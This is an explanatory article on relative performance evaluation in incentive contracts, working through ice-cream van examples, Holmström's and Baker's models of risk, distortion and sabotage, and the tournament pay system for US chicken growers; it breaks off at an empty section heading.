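# Relative performance evaluation: when comparison with peers is fair and when it can be manipulated

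## Why an agent is compared with its peers

Relative performance evaluation means rewarding someone for how their result compares with the results of others doing similar work. For example, a sales manager might pay a bonus for beating the team's average. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of the economic theory, gives the example of Ofwat, the British water regulator, which compares water companies with one another when it caps their prices. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from ranking their staff against each other by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have moved back towards it since 2022. Similar calculations are used in contracts for chicken growers, in American health insurance and in the training of AI language models.

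The usual reason for comparing an agent with his peers is to remove the effect of luck that affects them all. If everyone had a bad year, one person's bad year is weak evidence that he slacked off. The usual worry is that people may be able to manipulate the comparison, for instance by holding their colleagues back. The basic theory assumes that they can't, which makes it easier to learn.

Suppose a woman owns five ice-cream vans and hires a driver for each. Economists call her the principal, the party who sets the reward, and the drivers the agents, whose hidden choices she wants the reward to guide. She can't see whether a driver stays out until eight or goes home at five. She sees only his weekly takings, so she uses them as her performance measure and bases his pay on them. But takings also depend on the weather, rising for all five vans in a hot week and falling in a wet one. Luck that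 moves everyone's results together is called a common shock. Each driver also has private luck, such as a broken freezer or a street party. Much of the argument also depends on assuming that the vans work in separate districts, far enough apart that no driver can take customers from another or send him any.

### What the deduction removes and what it adds

Write driver *i*'s takings as

xᵢ = eᵢ + c + uᵢ

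where eᵢ is his effort, counted in the takings it brings in, c is the common shock and uᵢ is his private luck. The luck terms average out to zero and are independent of one another.

Noise in x costs the owner money because most drivers dislike risk. If they didn't mind it, she could rent each of them a van for a fixed fee and let him keep the takings, and he would work as hard as was worth his while. But most people want compensation for pay that varies unpredictably. Holmström (2016) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that the principal bears the cost of this risk, because she has to offer enough for the agent to take the job.

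In this example, takings are in hundreds of pounds. The weather contributes a variance of 9 (a standard deviation, or typical swing, of £300) and private luck contributes a variance of 4 (£200), so a driver's raw takings have a variance of 9 + 4 = 13.

Now the owner deducts a peer benchmark, the average takings of the other four drivers. That average contains their average effort, the same weather c, and the average of their private luck. After the subtraction the weather is gone. In its place the driver's measure has picked up a little of his colleagues' private luck, with a variance of 4 ÷ 4 = 1, since independent luck averages out as the group grows. The total is 4 + 1 = 5, against 13 before. (The deduction also takes off the colleagues' average effort. The owner can predict that and put it back through the fixed wage.)

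The driver has the same reason to work as before. If he brings in another £100 by working harder, his takings rise by £100 and the benchmark doesn't change, because it excludes his takings and nothing he does affects takings in the other districts.

She need not deduct the whole average. If she deducts a fraction b of it, with common variance C, private variance P and n peers, the variance of the measure is

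(1 − b)²C + P + b²P/n

which for the vans comes to 9(1 − b)² + 4 + b². The minimum lies at b = C/(C + P/n) = 9/10, where the variance is 4.9. The last tenth of the deduction would remove a trace of remaining weather and bring in slightly more of the other drivers' freezers. The step from 5 to 4.9 is hardly worth the trouble of explaining to the drivers; the step from 13 to 5 is where the money is. If the owner pays half of the measured result on top of a fixed wage, the typical swing in weekly pay falls from about £180 to about £111 at the best weight. Or she could leave the swing at £180 and raise the driver's share from 50 to about 81 per cent, which gives him a much stronger reason to stay out until eight.

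Full deduction lowers the variance only if P + P/n is smaller than C + P, which means the common variance must exceed the private variance divided by the number of peers (**C > P/n**). The figures below assume four peers and the same private luck.

| Common variance | No deduction | Full deduction | Best weight | Variance at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
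| 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

In a town where the weather barely matters (common variance 1), full deduction gains nothing, because it replaces one unit of variance from weather with one unit from other people's luck. Where drivers share no luck, it increases the variance. With one colleague for comparison, full deduction helps only if the common variance exceeds 4, but with a hundred colleagues the threshold falls to 0.04. However many peers there are, it can't bring the variance below 4, because this driver's freezer doesn't affect anyone else's takings.

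### Peers' results as evidence

The general principle behind this arithmetic is a few years older than its application to groups. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a principal who already sees the result x should also make pay depend on some further signal y. His answer, which economists now call the informativeness principle, is that she should do so if and only if y tells her something about the agent's action that x alone does not. Formally, let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together when the agent takes action a. The signal is worthless exactly when

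f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

because then, once the principal knows x, the action has no further bearing on y.

The proof covers two cases. If y is uninformative, varying pay with y only adds risk, and the principal can replace the varying pay with a sure payment that a risk-averse agent likes just as much and that costs her less. If y is informative, she can shift a little pay from values of y that suggest slacking to values that suggest effort. A small enough shift strengthens the agent's incentive to work while adding almost nothing to the pay he needs for bearing the risk. So even a very noisy signal has some value if it is free to collect and use.

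That may seem to clash with the second row of the table, where deducting a noisy average achieved nothing. But the peers' takings were useful there too, at half weight. Holmström himself warns that if the principal limits herself in advance to a narrow class of contracts, an informative signal may not improve on the best contract in that class. A rule that she must deduct the whole average or none of it is about as narrow as they come. (His derivation also relies on a mathematical shortcut, the "first-order approach", which checks only that small changes of effort don't pay. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) supplies a condition that takes large changes into account as well.)

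A signal can be informative even if it isn't about the agent. In Holmström's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Suppose the owner learns that the part that failed was one the repairman couldn't control. That is a fact about luck, but it changes what the owner can infer about his work from the breakdown, and he should be paid more than if a part he did control had failed after the same running time. The other drivers' takings work in the same way. As long as a driver can't affect them, they aren't direct evidence of what he did, but they are evidence of the weather, which helps in judging him by his own takings.

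Holmström argues in the lecture that relative evaluation makes a driver answer for less of what he can't control. The driver's own takings already depend on things outside his control, and deducting something correlated with those things removes part of their effect. This is his reply to the objection that, because no driver controls what the others sell, comparing them breaks the accountants' maxim that people should answer only for what they control.

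*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1981 working paper, published in a journal in 1982) concludes that comparing agents is useful only for extracting information and that "competition per se is worthless," which conflicts with much management folklore. If the ice-cream owner knew exactly how the weather affected sales, she could deduct that effect and ignore the other vans. She should also ignore them if the vans shared no luck. The result assumes that people care only about their pay and their effort. Fleckinger and colleagues note that people who want status for its own sake do work harder under relative pay, so the folklore may be partly right.

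The 1982 paper also explains why a plain average is a good benchmark. Under its assumptions about how luck behaves, the mean of the agents' results holds all the information about the common shock that the individual results contain, so the principal can base each agent's pay on only his own result and the mean.

The argument so far assumes that weather simply adds to takings, but an extra hour's work may sell far more ice cream in a heatwave than in drizzle. *Common shocks and relative compensation* (Magill and Quinzii, 2006) shows how pay should depend on peers' results in that case. If an agent's results are poor, his pay should still fall as his peers do better, because their success suggests that he had good conditions and didn't use them. If his results are high enough, his pay should *rise* with theirs, because in good conditions a very high result is more likely to have come from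 hard work. Magill and Quinzii had in mind chief executives, whose option-heavy pay rose with the stock market in the 1990s. Deducting the peer average is right when the shock doesn't change the productivity of effort, so whoever sets the pay has to check whether that is true of the job.

### Averages and tournaments

A prize for the month's best driver also compares drivers, but it depends only on their rank. Economists call this kind of reward a tournament. The winner gets the same prize whether the lead is £10 or £500, whereas a driver paid by comparison with an average earns a good deal more for being £500 ahead than for being £10 ahead.

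Lazear and Rosen began the economic study of tournaments in 1981 by comparing them with a piece rate and with a fixed target. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, extended the comparison to any number of risk-averse agents and to the best possible individual contracts. In their model, as with the vans, an agent's result depends only on his own effort and on luck. They found that individual contracts beat the best tournament when there is no common shock, and that the best tournament does better when the common shock is variable enough. They explained this by the same trade-off between C and P/n: a tournament measures an agent against his opponent's result, which is itself random, and this helps him if the randomness is mostly luck they share but otherwise only adds noise.

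Ranking drivers without regard to the size of the lead has a practical advantage. The owner had to know how variable the weather was to find the best weight of 0.9, but she doesn't need to know this to design the best tournament. Green and Stokey show that this is because a shock that adds the same amount to everyone's result leaves the order unchanged. In a large enough group, rank reflects a driver's result net of weather so accurately that the owner does as well as if she could observe the shock directly. Their tournaments can have a different prize for every place, but Fleckinger and colleagues caution that with many contestants and few prizes, rewards become rare and jump abruptly with small differences in results, which adds a new risk for people who dislike risk.

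### When to reward agents together

Sometimes the principal should pay an agent more when his peers do well. The simplest reason is again to filter out noise. Suppose an ice-cream seller's colleague in the next district sells hot soup. A good week for soup means a cold week, so decent ice-cream takings that week are a sign of hard work. The best weight on the soup seller's results is therefore negative, which means the owner should add them to the ice-cream seller's results instead of subtracting them. Fleckinger and colleagues prove a general version for two agents who each either succeed or fail and whose efforts don't affect one another. When the agents' luck is positively correlated, the cheapest scheme pays an agent for succeeding while the other fails. When it is negatively correlated, the cheapest scheme pays for joint success. With no correlation, the principal loses nothing by paying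 each agent on his own result.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, shows that joint pay can be best even without correlated luck, because a manager doesn't know everything her agents might do. Suppose a success is worth 1 to her, and an agent who works always succeeds, at a cost to himself of 0.25. He may also have some way of shirking that costs him nothing and succeeds with a probability she doesn't know. If she pays 0.5 for each individual success, shirking tempts him only if it succeeds more than half the time. Her worst case is therefore a shirker who succeeds just over half the time, which leaves her about 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 per agent. If she instead pays each agent 0.5 only when both succeed, an agent whose peer works is still tempted to shirk only if shirking succeeds more than half the time. But when both shirk, a success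 earns the bonus only about half the time, so she keeps about 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 per agent. This matters to a real manager only to the extent that she should plan for the worst case, and she probably shouldn't if she has a fair idea of her agents' options. Kambhampati also notes that relative evaluation is best if a common demand shock drives both results.

Yildirim looks at people who work for their reputation instead of a bonus. Strong colleagues suggest that the employer recruits talented people, which raises an outsider's opinion of each of them, but they also make any one person's good result weaker evidence of effort. Suppose each outside employer sees only the rating of the person it might hire, and each person's luck is independent. Then the rating that induces the most effort adds credit for colleagues' success if luck varies more than talent, and deducts credit for it if talent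 varies more. Shared luck favours deduction, and a little can be enough. For identical agents whose talent has half the variance of their luck and whose talents have a correlation of 0.6, the best rating switches to deduction once the correlation in luck passes 0.15. Under an ordinary bonus contract this tension would not arise, because unknown talent would be one more kind of luck to filter out.

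In all three of these arguments, no agent's effort affects another's result. When it does, there is a more familiar reason for joint pay. Fleckinger and colleagues give the example of two retailers who sell complementary products for one manufacturer. When one retailer promotes his own product, he also brings customers to the other. If the manufacturer deducted the second retailer's sales from the first one's pay, it would penalize the first for bringing in those customers.

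## The condition for an undistorted comparison

Like the two retailers, ice-cream vans that work close together can affect each other's takings. If the owner compares their drivers, the comparison may involve distortion, a gap between how an agent's actions change his performance measure and how they change what the principal values.

Distortion can also occur without comparisons. The general problem takes its name from Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Autor (2003), in *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, illustrates it with Tandem and Stratus, two competing computer companies whose financial years ended in different quarters. Each company's sales jumped at the end of its own financial year. The business cycle would have affected both companies at the same time, so Autor thinks managers were most likely gaming their targets.

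George Baker turned Kerr's idea into a model in a 1992 paper, *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, and applied the model to relative pay. In the older theory, an agent who disliked risk had, at worst, too little reason to work. In Baker's model, even an agent who doesn't mind risk can have too much reason to work, or work hard at the wrong times.

### An agent who knows more than the principal

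Baker starts from the fact that the person doing the job usually knows more about it than the person paying for it. For example, an ice-cream driver might learn at lunchtime that there is a fair in the next street. The owner doesn't know about the fair, so even if she could see how hard he worked, she couldn't tell whether he had worked the right amount.

Let V be the value of the driver's work to the owner, which for now is just his takings, and let R be the average takings of his peers. The performance measure is

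P = V − R

and his pay is S + bP, where S is a fixed wage and b is the rate, or the share of each measured pound that he keeps. (In the variance formula earlier, b was the fraction of the average to deduct and P was the private variance. Here they are the rate of pay and the performance measure.)

The owner and the driver first agree on S and b. The driver then learns what kind of evening it is before choosing his effort e. One more unit of effort would add Vₑ in value, Rₑ to the benchmark and Pₑ to the measure. All three can differ from one evening to the next.

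Suppose a unit of effort brings in £10 on a fair evening and £5 on an ordinary one, and the two kinds of evening are equally common. If e units of effort cost the driver the equivalent of £e²/2, the next unit costs him about £e. He should stop when that cost reaches what the next unit would bring in, which means 10 units of effort on fair evenings and 5 on ordinary ones. A fair evening then yields £100 of takings at an effort cost of £50, and an ordinary one yields £25 at an effort cost of £12.50. The average surplus, meaning takings minus the cost of effort, is £31.25.

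If the owner ordered the same effort every evening, the best level would be 7.5 units, which would give an average surplus of about £28.13. The driver's knowledge is therefore worth about £3.12 an evening, provided his pay gives him a reason to use it.

Under the contract, a unit of effort earns him b × Pₑ, so he works until

e = bPₑ = b(Vₑ − Rₑ)

If his effort doesn't affect the benchmark, Rₑ = 0 and Pₑ equals Vₑ on every evening. At a rate of 1, he puts in 10 units of effort on fair evenings and 5 on ordinary ones, which is what the owner would have chosen if she had known about the fair. She doesn't need to know his effort or which kind of evening it is. Baker's condition for an undistorted comparison when effort is hidden is that **the agent's effort must not affect the benchmark**.

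The benchmark can still change, even double in a heatwave, and Rₑ will be zero as long as this driver did not contribute to the change. With b = 1, he keeps his own takings and pays the owner R − S, so in effect he rents the van at a price that rises in good weeks and falls in bad ones.

Baker leaves out risk so that any failure in the model must come from the measure. A driver who dislikes risk would get a lower rate, say one half, and would put in 5 units of work on fair evenings and 2.5 on ordinary ones. That is too little work, but he still works twice as hard when the work is worth twice as much, so the comparison hasn't distorted his choices.

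The warning behind the condition predates Baker's model. Gibbons and Murphy (1989), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, a working paper published in a journal in 1990, pointed out that relative pay gives people a reason to sabotage their co-workers' measured performance. They also thought relative pay less suitable where co-workers' output is expensive to measure or where one worker's output depends on another's, as in a team. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) focused mainly on uncooperative behaviour under relative rewards. Baker's algebra makes it possible to calculate how much the problem costs.

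### When effort moves the benchmark

Suppose the owner compares her driver with a single van that belongs to another firm, so she doesn't care what it sells. The driver's measure is his sales minus the rival's. On fair evenings the two vans park near each other, and each unit of his effort brings in £10 for him and £5 for the rival, so his measure rises by only £5. On ordinary evenings he can sell more only by taking customers from the rival. Each unit of effort then brings him £5 and costs the rival £5, so his measure rises by £10.

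The comparison now pays him most for the work that is worth least. Autor takes from Baker an example with these same values of Vₑ and Pₑ, though the story about the vans isn't theirs. One might guess that the owner should set the rate at zero or below, since the measure and the value move in opposite directions. But she still wants some work done every evening. The driver's effort is bPₑ, so the average surplus at rate b is

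b × E[VₑPₑ] − ½b² × E[Pₑ²]

where E means the average over evenings. The rate that makes this as large as possible is

b* = E[VₑPₑ] / E[Pₑ²]

which here comes to 50 ÷ 62.5 = 0.8. The driver puts in 4 units of effort on fair evenings, when he should put in 10, and 8 on ordinary evenings, when he should put in 5. The average surplus falls from £31.25 to £20, which is well below the £28.13 that a fixed order would produce if the owner could enforce one.

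Baker usually writes this formula in units chosen so that Vₑ and Pₑ both average 1:

b* = (1 + ρσᵥσₚ) / (1 + σₚ²)

Here σᵥ and σₚ are the standard deviations of Vₑ and Pₑ across circumstances, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation is perfect and the spreads are equal, the best rate is 1 and nothing goes to waste. If the correlation is zero, the best rate is 1/(1 + σₚ²), because the more the reward for effort varies for irrelevant reasons, the more effort the driver puts in at the wrong times. (The formula is exact when effort costs half its square and each unit of effort adds the same amount on a given evening. Otherwise it is an approximation.)

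Both the correlation and the spreads refer to the effects of *effort*. The weather can make two vans' takings move together almost perfectly, even when one driver's effort affects his takings very differently from his lead over the other van. A high correlation between results is a good reason to compare them, but the owner can't infer from it whether the comparison will distort the driver's choices.

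### When the principal can see effort

In the older theory, a principal who could see effort could solve her problem by paying for the right amount of it and ignoring the results. In Baker's model she still doesn't know the right amount, because she doesn't know what kind of evening it was. But seeing effort lets her pay one rate, b₁, for the performance that the driver's effort would produce on average, and another, b₂, for the difference between the actual measure and that average. The first rate gets him to work hard enough overall, and the second gets him to use what he knows.

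The best rates are

b₁ = E[Vₑ] / E[Pₑ]  and  b₂ = cov(Vₑ, Pₑ) / var(Pₑ)

For the driver who sometimes helps the rival van and sometimes takes its customers, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is −1. He is paid for his effort but loses a pound for every pound by which his lead exceeds what that effort would normally produce. This is strange, but it works, because the reward for a unit of effort becomes 7.5 − (5 − 7.5) = £10 on fair evenings and 7.5 − (10 − 7.5) = £5 on ordinary ones. If the driver could hide his effort, he would sign the contract and then shirk.

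Two rates can correct nearly any measure when there are only two kinds of evening. When there are many kinds, they achieve the ideal only if Vₑ and Pₑ are perfectly correlated. For relative pay, this condition allows two exceptions to the rule that effort must not affect the benchmark.

One exception is a constant effect. Suppose each unit of the driver's effort raises the rival's takings by £2 on any evening, perhaps because his jingle makes people think of ice cream. A unit of effort then raises his measure by £8 on fair evenings and £3 on ordinary ones. If the owner sets b₂ at 1 and b₁ at about 1.36, the rewards return to £10 and £5.

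The comparison is also undistorted when the effect on the benchmark is perfectly correlated with the effect on value. If the driver's effort does more for the benchmark on exactly those evenings when it does more for the owner, and the two effects have a fixed relation, the measure still contains all the information she needs to reward him correctly.

If the owner can't see effort, she can set only one rate, and the constant effect reduces the surplus somewhat. A single rate multiplies 8 and 3 by the same amount, so the rewards stay in the ratio 8 to 3, but the driver needs them in the ratio 2 to 1. The best single rate is about 1.30. It gives an average surplus of about £30.91, only 34p short of the ideal, so breaking the condition slightly needn't reduce the surplus much.

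### An agent who belongs to his own average

Self-inclusion is one common way of moving the benchmark that a single rate can correct completely. Suppose the owner deducts the average of all five vans instead of the average of the other four. When a driver brings in another £100, he raises the benchmark by £20 without any scheming, so his measure goes up by only £80.

In general, let the agent make up a share s of the average, and let Q be the average of everybody else. Then

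R = sV + (1 − s)Q

and so

P = V − R = (1 − s)(V − Q)

The self-inclusive measure equals (1 − s)(V − Q), where V − Q is the measure based on the leave-one-out average. The driver can't affect Q, so each pound of improvement adds 1 − s pounds to his measure. If the owner uses a rate of 1, the driver works as though his efforts were worth only 1 − s of their true value. If she raises the rate to 1/(1 − s), the two factors cancel and he chooses the right effort on every kind of evening.

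With five vans, s is 0.2 and a unit of effort earns £8 on fair evenings and £4 on ordinary ones. The ratio is still 2 to 1, so a single rate of 1.25 restores them to £10 and £5. The owner doesn't need to see his effort or know about the fair. The correction adds no risk, because 1.25 times the self-inclusive measure equals the leave-one-out measure, including all its noise.

If she doesn't correct the rate, she loses a fraction s² of the surplus, at least when effort costs half its square and the rate would otherwise have been 1.

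| Agent's share of the average | Credit for £1 of improvement | Rate that restores incentives | Surplus lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95p | 1.05 | 0.25% |
| 20% | 80p | 1.25 | 4% |
| 50% | 50p | 2 | 25% |
| 80% | 20p | 5 | 64% |

Including an agent in its own comparison average makes little difference in a large group of equally weighted agents, but it matters a great deal when one agent makes up most of the average, as can happen with a Medicare care organisation that treats many of the patients in its region. If the agent makes up the whole average, its measure is always zero, and changing the rate cannot correct this.

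At first sight this contradicts Baker's condition, because a self-included agent does affect R and yet his hidden effort can go where it should. The difference comes from the units. Baker takes the measure as V − R, without multiplying it by anything, and £8 and £4 are then simply different from £10 and £5. But the agent's pay depends on b times the measure, and the principal chooses b. Autor makes the same allowance in his account of the model, where the two measures need only be proportional. Stated more generally, the condition for hidden effort is that

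Rₑ = sVₑ, with the same s, below 1, in all circumstances

Baker's version is the case where s is zero. Self-inclusion also falls under his second exception, since its effect on the benchmark is perfectly correlated with its effect on value. Strict proportionality between the two effects is enough when effort is hidden, but perfect correlation alone isn't, as the jingle showed.

The correction can fail in practice. Agents of different sizes need different rates, and a firm that pays everyone at one rate will give its largest agents the weakest incentives. The rate may also be capped. If the principal will never pay out more than the whole measured gain, an agent who makes up half the average can earn at most 50p for each pound of improvement. And if the agent can change his own share, say by taking on or dropping customers, the principal can no longer treat s as a constant and cancel it. It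 is usually easier to leave the agent out of his own average.

### A worked example of sabotage

Leaving a driver's own takings out of the average doesn't stop him from lowering it by sabotaging the other drivers, for example by letting down their tyres. Suppose one owner has all five vans, each driver's benchmark is the average of the other four, and amounts are in hundreds of pounds a week. A driver can put in useful effort e, which adds e to his own takings, and harmful effort h, which takes h off the combined takings of his four peers and so lowers their average by h/4. Useful effort costs him e²/2 and harmful effort costs him h²/2.

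Leaving luck aside, his actions change his measure by

e + 0.25h

but they change the owner's total takings by

e − h

At rate b, he chooses e = b and h = 0.25b. The surplus, which counts the damage to the other vans and the cost of both kinds of effort, is

b − 0.25b − ½b² − ½(0.25b)² = 0.75b − (17/32)b²

The best rate is 12/17, or about 0.71, and the surplus is about 0.26. If sabotage were impossible, the best rate would be 1 and the surplus 0.50. The owner therefore loses nearly half of the possible surplus, even though the driver's harmful effort is only a quarter of his useful effort. If she had kept the rate at 1, the surplus would have been only about 0.22.

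This is the earlier formula for b* with two actions in place of two kinds of evening. The top of the fraction is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0.25 = 0.75 and the bottom is 1² + 0.25² = 1.0625. Cutting the rate reduces both work and sabotage, and the owner accepts somewhat less work to get somewhat less sabotage. Lazear reached a similar conclusion about salaries. If pay depends on comparison, narrower pay gaps reduce the reward for harming a colleague, and he found that some narrowing within the group is efficient. Personnel managers often say that narrow gaps prevent conflict, but he noted that this is far from obvious, since the better workers may resent them.

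Who owns the peers makes a large difference. If the four vans belonged to other firms, the owner would lose nothing when their takings fell. She would still pay indirectly for the driver's wasted effort, because his wage has to make the job worth taking. But her best rate would be about 0.94 and her surplus about 0.47. She would have much less reason to prevent the sabotage, although it would still harm the rival firms and their customers.

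Honest work can harm peers too, and the theory is less clear about this case. Fleckinger and colleagues consider two retailers who sell the same product for one manufacturer, where each one's effort draws customers away from the other. They find that relative pay is the best scheme. If one retailer's effort tends to reduce the other's sales, then poor sales by the other are evidence that the first was working, so the cheapest way to reward effort is to pay a retailer for succeeding when its peer fails. However, their model assumes that each retailer either works or doesn't, and that the manufacturer has already decided it wants both to work.

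The result doesn't hold for an agent who can choose where to look for sales. Suppose a driver can either find £100 of new custom or take £100 of custom from the owner's other vans. New custom raises his measure by £100, while poached custom raises it by £125 because it also lowers the average of his four peers by £25. But poached custom is worth nothing to the owner. Ordinary commission on the driver's own takings is already flawed because it pays the same for both, and the comparison makes this worse by paying more for poaching. Pay based on the combined takings of all five vans would remove the flaw, but his pay would then also depend on the other drivers' luck.

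### How much distortion is worth accepting

If the driver in the sabotage example didn't mind risk, the owner should drop the comparison. She could pay him on his own takings at a rate of 1, he would have no reason to tamper with anyone's tyres, and the surplus would be 0.50. The comparison is worth considering only because it filters out the effect of the weather, so she has to weigh the distortion it adds against the risk it removes. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) proposes judging performance measures in general by these two properties, and argues that many problems in designing real contracts are trade-offs between them. A small distortion can be well worth accepting for a large cut in risk.

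We can use the van example to see how small this is. A driver's own takings had a variance of 13, and deducting the full peer average reduced it to 5. Suppose he would give up £5 a week to avoid a typical swing of £100 in his pay, and that this amount rises in proportion to the variance. The table compares sabotage as strong as in the example with a milder kind, in which a unit of harmful effort lowers the peer average by only 0.05.

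| Basis of pay | Best rate | Weekly surplus per driver |
|---|---|---|
| Own takings only | 0.43 | £21.70 |
| Full comparison, no sabotage | 0.67 | £33.30 |
| Full comparison, mild sabotage | 0.66 | £32.60 |
| Full comparison, strong sabotage | 0.48 | £18.00 |
| 40% of the average deducted, strong sabotage | 0.51 | £23.10 |

Mild sabotage costs about 70p a week, while filtering out the weather gains more than £11, so the owner should keep the comparison. Strong sabotage costs more than the whole gain, so full comparison then beats pay based on own takings only if the driver would give up at least about £11, rather than £5, to avoid the same swing in pay.

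In the last row, the owner deducts only about 0.4 of the average, compared with the 0.9 that was best without sabotage. This leaves the driver's pay more exposed to the weather, but it also cuts his reward for lowering the average by more than half, and the result is slightly better than ignoring the peers. These figures depend on the owner knowing how easily her drivers can harm each other, which she probably doesn't. If she has to guess, the table suggests that guessing too low can cost her more than the comparison could have saved.

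### Four ways to move a benchmark

An agent can move the benchmark if his own result is counted in it, because any improvement he makes then raises the benchmark and offsets part of his gain. He can change his peers' results by sabotaging them, taking their customers or helping them. He can agree with his peers that they will all work less, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged, although Fleckinger and colleagues note that the agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which each, acting alone, would rather break the agreement. Or he can influence who his peers are, for instance by applying for jobs beside inept co-workers, as Gibbons and Murphy warned.

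## Chicken growers paid against the group average

Chicken farming in the United States comes close to meeting Baker's condition. Large poultry companies own the chickens but pay independent farmers, called contract growers, to raise them. According to Popular Information's *Massive giveaway to Trump donors buried in obscure government document*, the company supplies the birds, feed and veterinary care and dictates the production methods. The grower provides the sheds and labour. When the birds are big enough, the company collects them and pays the grower a fee for each pound of live chicken.

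The company can't see whether a grower gets up at three in the morning to fix a fan. But it knows how many chicks and how much feed it sent him, and how many pounds of chicken it got back, so it can work out what each pound cost. A grower who looks after his birds gets more meat from the same feed, and his cost is lower. The company compares him with the other growers whose flocks it settles in the same period, often the same week:

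fee per pound = base rate + (group's average cost − grower's own cost)

The industry calls this the tournament system, although the fee depends on the size of the gap, not just rank. Marinakis (2008), in *Tournaments and Piece Rates under Limited Liability, Liquidity Constraints and Peer Effects*, writes the general version as b + β(xᵢ − x̄), where b is the base payment, xᵢ the agent's output, x̄ the average output and β the bonus factor. In the chicken formula above, β is 1 and the signs are reversed because lower costs are better.

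### What a grower can move

A grower can hardly affect the other growers' costs. They work on separate farms. He can't use up their feed, and he can't take their customers, because the company takes every bird. He could in principle let a disease spread from his flock to a neighbour's, but he would lose his own birds first.

The easiest way for a grower to move the group's average cost is to give good advice. In a group of ten, helping a neighbour save a cent a pound lowers the average by a tenth of a cent, and the helper's fee falls by the same amount. Marinakis looked for a similar effect among students by comparing relative and absolute grading in two college classes with the same teacher and the same eight homework assignments. Relative grading helped prevent students from sharing answers, but it also reduced their effort, which he had not expected. The result may not apply to growers,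 because their income is at stake rather than a homework mark.

Growers also have a little influence over whom they compete with. When a company offers contracts for different sizes of bird, better growers tend to choose the larger birds, so a mediocre grower may face weaker competitors by raising small ones.

A shock cancels when it adds about the same amount to every grower's cost, as a hot summer or a poor batch of feed sent to every farm does. A broken fan on one farm doesn't cancel. A rise in the price of feed cancels only partly, because it adds more to the costs of growers who use more feed. If one grower uses 1.8 pounds of feed for each pound of chicken and another uses 2, the gap between them is 3 cents when feed costs 15 cents a pound and 4 cents when it costs 20. The company can avoid this by valuing feed at a fixed price in the settlement.

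### One settlement with ten growers

Suppose ten growers each deliver 250,000 pounds of chicken and the base rate is 6 cents a pound. Their costs, in cents per pound, are 37, 38, 39, 39, 40, 40, 41, 41, 42 and 43, which average 40. Four of these growers illustrate the range of pay.

| Grower's cost per pound | Fee per pound | Payment for the flock |
|---|---|---|
| 37¢ | 9¢ | $22,500 |
| 38¢ | 8¢ | $20,000 |
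| 40¢ | 6¢ | $15,000 |
| 43¢ | 3¢ | $7,500 |

If a heatwave adds 2 cents to everyone's cost, the average rises to 42 cents and nobody's fee changes. If the company compared each grower with a fixed standard of 40 cents instead, the heatwave would cut every grower's fee by $5,000.

Suppose one of the growers at 40 cents finds a way to save a cent a pound. His cost falls to 39 cents, and the group average, which includes him, falls to 39.9. His fee rises by 0.9 cents a pound, or $2,250 for the flock, although he saved the company $2,500. This is the self-inclusion problem with a share of one tenth. A bonus factor of about 1.11 would correct it, but on the earlier assumptions leaving it uncorrected wastes only 1 per cent of the surplus.

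The saving also lowers the other nine growers' fees by 0.1 cents each. That comes to $250 a grower, or $2,250 in total, which equals the first grower's gain. The company pays the ten growers $150,000 whatever they do, because their differences from the average always add up to zero. If all ten saved a cent, none would earn anything extra, so they have a reason to hold back together if they can agree to, as some fruit pickers did.

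Marinakis points out that because the average bonus is zero, the base rate has to compensate growers for their effort. The company's bill is then fixed, and it bears the whole of any common shock. A company at risk of bankruptcy may prefer an ordinary piece rate, which automatically cuts the bill when production is poor. In his model, comparison is the better contract only if the company's liquidation value is high enough. He notes that in 1999 Tsoulouhas and Vukina used the company's limited liability to explain why chicken companies compare their growers and pig companies don't.

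### What the settlement records show

In *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, Knoeber and Thurman (1994) tested three predictions using records of broiler (meat chicken) growers who had worked under both a tournament and a linear scheme like the one above.

The first was that raising all the prizes by the same amount would not change performance. In the settlement above, a base rate of 7 cents would pay every grower $2,500 more, but saving a cent would still earn 0.9 cents. The second was that the better growers in a group of mixed ability would take fewer risks. A grower who expects to win a prize has little reason to gamble, but a weak grower may need a lucky flock to have any chance. The third was that companies would handicap growers of unequal ability, or avoid mixing them, because nobody has much reason to try when the winner is obvious.

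The evidence was consistent with all three, which is good support for the idea that growers respond to differences in pay as the theory describes, and that companies know it. It doesn't measure how much more chicken growers produce under the comparison than they would under a fixed standard.

The mix of growers matters in a different way when pay depends on the gap. Take the grower at 40 cents, who earned $15,000. If his next group is stronger, and the other nine average 38 cents, the group average is 38.2 and his fee falls to 4.2 cents. He gets $10,500 for exactly the same work. But his reward for saving another cent is still 0.9 cents, so on this simple account the stronger group costs him money without weakening his incentive. (Under other assumptions growers work harder in a more varied group, and one model fitted to settlement records suggests that companies could gain more from such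 mixing than growers would lose.)

*Regulating Broiler Contracts* (Tsoulouhas and Vukina, 2001) attributes much of the growers' discontent to this "group composition risk". It corresponds to the noise that the other ice-cream drivers' private luck added to the comparison. Suppose that, shared luck aside, growers' costs have a standard deviation of 2 cents, and that the company draws the groups at random. The average of nine other growers then has a standard deviation of about 0.67 cents, which moves a grower's fee by about 0.6 cents, or $1,500 a flock. If shared luck typically moves costs by more than that, his income is still steadier with the comparison than with a fixed standard. A grower who always lands in a strong group, however, has no good draws to offset the bad ones.

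Tsoulouhas and Vukina used a theoretical model to ask whether the government should make companies switch to fixed standards. They found that the switch alone could leave growers with less insurance and no increase in welfare, but that it could help growers if the government also regulated the size of the piece rate. Levy and Vukina later built a related model, set its main parameters from North Carolina settlement records, and concluded that banning payment against the group average would reduce welfare.

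### When the company can move the comparison

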